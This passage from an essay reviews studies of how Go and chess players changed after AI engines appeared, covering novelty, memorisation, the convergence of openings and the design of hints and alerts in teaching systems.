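Novel moves improved the most, but only enough to match other moves. Before AlphaGo, playing a novel move lowered a player's winning probability by about 0.6 percentage points, and afterwards by about 0.1. This suggests that players became better at choosing new moves. It doesn't show that novelty was the reason their play improved, and the researchers leave that question open.

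Every professional could follow AlphaGo's games, so this study has no comparison group. AI is a likely cause because the change came suddenly after a long plateau, but the timing alone can't show what players learned from it. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), comes closer to showing this. It examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and separated two events. From March 2016, players could see the moves AlphaGo had chosen. From October 2017, they could also run the open-source program Leela Zero on any position, see its evaluation of each move and explore how it would reply.

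Go players barely improved when they had only AlphaGo's published games to study, but clearly improved once they could use programs like Leela Zero. Players doing military service, who couldn't study with the programs, didn't improve. The researchers conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. But players could also ask Leela Zero about any position, as often as they liked, and that might have helped even if the program had shown no reasoning. The comparison with players in the military is good evidence that access to the programs mattered, but it can't show whether players gained from seeing the reasoning or from being able to ask about any position.

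A newer study makes the timing look less clear. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured the "tension" in professional games, roughly how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Tension was higher after 2016 and closer to the level in games between strong programs, but it began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues point out that a new type of program had appeared shortly before, but professionals probably had little to learn from it. Some of the change in style may therefore have had other causes. The study describes a trend and has no comparison group, so it can't show that AI taught players to handle complexity, as its title says.

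### Memorised moves or better judgement

A professional could score higher simply by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest still improved.
- They looked at different stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had left every known sequence, but moves 21 to 50 also improved.
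- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had come before AlphaGo. Players still left known paths earlier than before.

These tests rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which players recite whole sequences from the start of the game, but players could still be remembering smaller pieces. Go players often treat a corner of the board as a separate problem, and the same corner can occur in thousands of games that differ elsewhere. A player could recall a memorised corner on move 25 even if the full board position was new.

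The first test has a similar weakness. Players studied with several programs, which sometimes rank different moves first when the moves are nearly equal in value. If a professional played a move memorised from Leela Zero and KataGo ranked another first, the test would count the memorised move as the player's own.

The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues also found that the improvement was limited to the first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 were no better than before, although players had the most room to improve there. If the programs had taught professionals to judge positions better in general, play in the middle of the game should have improved somewhat too. The pattern fits better with knowledge that players can prepare at home, whether they understand it or have only memorised it, although good judgement may simply be much harder to apply once fighting starts.

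Professionals seem to have learned more than fixed sequences, but nobody has shown that they learned ideas they can use in any position. A better test would start games from unusual positions, as Chess960 does in chess, and compare professionals who have studied heavily with engines to those who have not.

### Fewer openings

If everyone studies with the same few programs, they may all start to play alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined standard corner patterns in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

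The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of those played before 2017 and as much as 37% soon afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen patterns would be the same rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The pattern that became most popular had hardly ever appeared before, and its share reached 18.7%.

Players became more original and more alike at the same time. This is possible because a new corner pattern makes a game different from every earlier game on record, and many players can adopt the same pattern. Games with identical corners can also differ elsewhere on the board, so a measure based on the whole board can show more novelty even while the corners converge.

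The strongest professionals converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that players in the top tenth used, compared with 52.6% in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand the programs' choices better and can work out how to continue. Top players might also spend more time preparing. Like the other Go studies of this period, this one compares the years before and after the programs arrived, so it can't show which explanation is right. But the long stability beforehand makes it likely that the programs caused the change.

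Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to Lichess between 2020 and 2023 to look for a causal effect on the variety of openings people played. The release notes for 24 of the updates mentioned analysis, and the other 18 updates were unrelated to it. Most users wouldn't have known when an update was coming, so a sudden change in the openings played might be due to the update. The researchers measured the variety of openings each day and compared the days before and after each update, using 100 random dates as a check. The table shows the changes in standard deviations.

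| | 15 days before and after | 30 days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that mentioned analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Other updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The design is clever, but the evidence is fragile. The drop of 0.14 is barely significant (p = 0.043), and Lichess released a major update about every three weeks, so the periods overlap. An update that mentions analysis might only fix a minor fault, without leading anyone to use analysis more. The rise after other updates shows that new features can affect openings for reasons unrelated to engines, such as by drawing people to puzzles.

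A loss of variety isn't necessarily bad. Choi and colleagues found that the new Go patterns were fairer to both sides than the old ones, so players may have dropped the old ones because they were weaker. Riedl and Bogert accept that this could explain part of their result. It would be more worrying if players were abandoning moves that are just as good as the one the engine ranks first.

### When to help, how much to reveal and who decides

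The experiment with the button is the most direct guide to timing. The students who had only alerts also saw many solutions, but always after they had committed to a move. A teaching system should probably also wait for the student's move before showing the solution, especially in positions the student has a fair chance of solving. Engines that predict human moves could help find these positions. But making the student choose first may not be enough. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, people who decided before seeing the AI's advice still learned nothing, although they had a single session instead of 12 weeks of practice.

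Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. The chess experiment tested neither idea. In the spider game that Callaway and colleagues used to teach planning, delays after mistakes made little difference unless people also saw what they should have done. A delay before a hint could work better, because students can use the time to think about the position, but some would just wait.

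How much an engine should reveal seems to depend on what the player is doing. Go professionals improved when they could see a program's evaluations and explore its replies, which gave them far more information than an alert would. But they were studying rather than playing a game, and they knew enough to ask good questions. A club player could get the same access after a game and only alerts during it.

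Alerts also reveal that a position contains a strong move. Nobody tells players this in a tournament, and noticing it is a large part of the skill. The students with alerts improved on tests without them, so they didn't become completely dependent. Still, a system could gradually stop giving alerts and check whether the student keeps looking for strong moves in the right positions. It could also have its engine blunder now and then, as Gaessler and Piezunka suggest, so that students learn to punish mistakes.

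It is harder to say whether the student or the system should choose. Students with free access to solutions used them more and more, even though they expected to learn less. On Lichess, people mostly reviewed the games they had won. Both results favour letting the system decide. But the students who would have preferred no tips seem to have known what was good for them when they weren't in the middle of a difficult game. A platform could ask students before each game whether they want the button and hold them to their answer. This would leave the choice to the student, and researchers could test it by adding a third group to the same experiment.

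A system that teaches thousands of people should also avoid presenting one engine's top choice as the only good move. McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs of AlphaZero can settle on different replies in the same opening. A teacher built on one run would therefore steer every student towards that run's choice. It could instead show all the moves within a few centipawns of the best one and let students pick the positions they want to learn to play.
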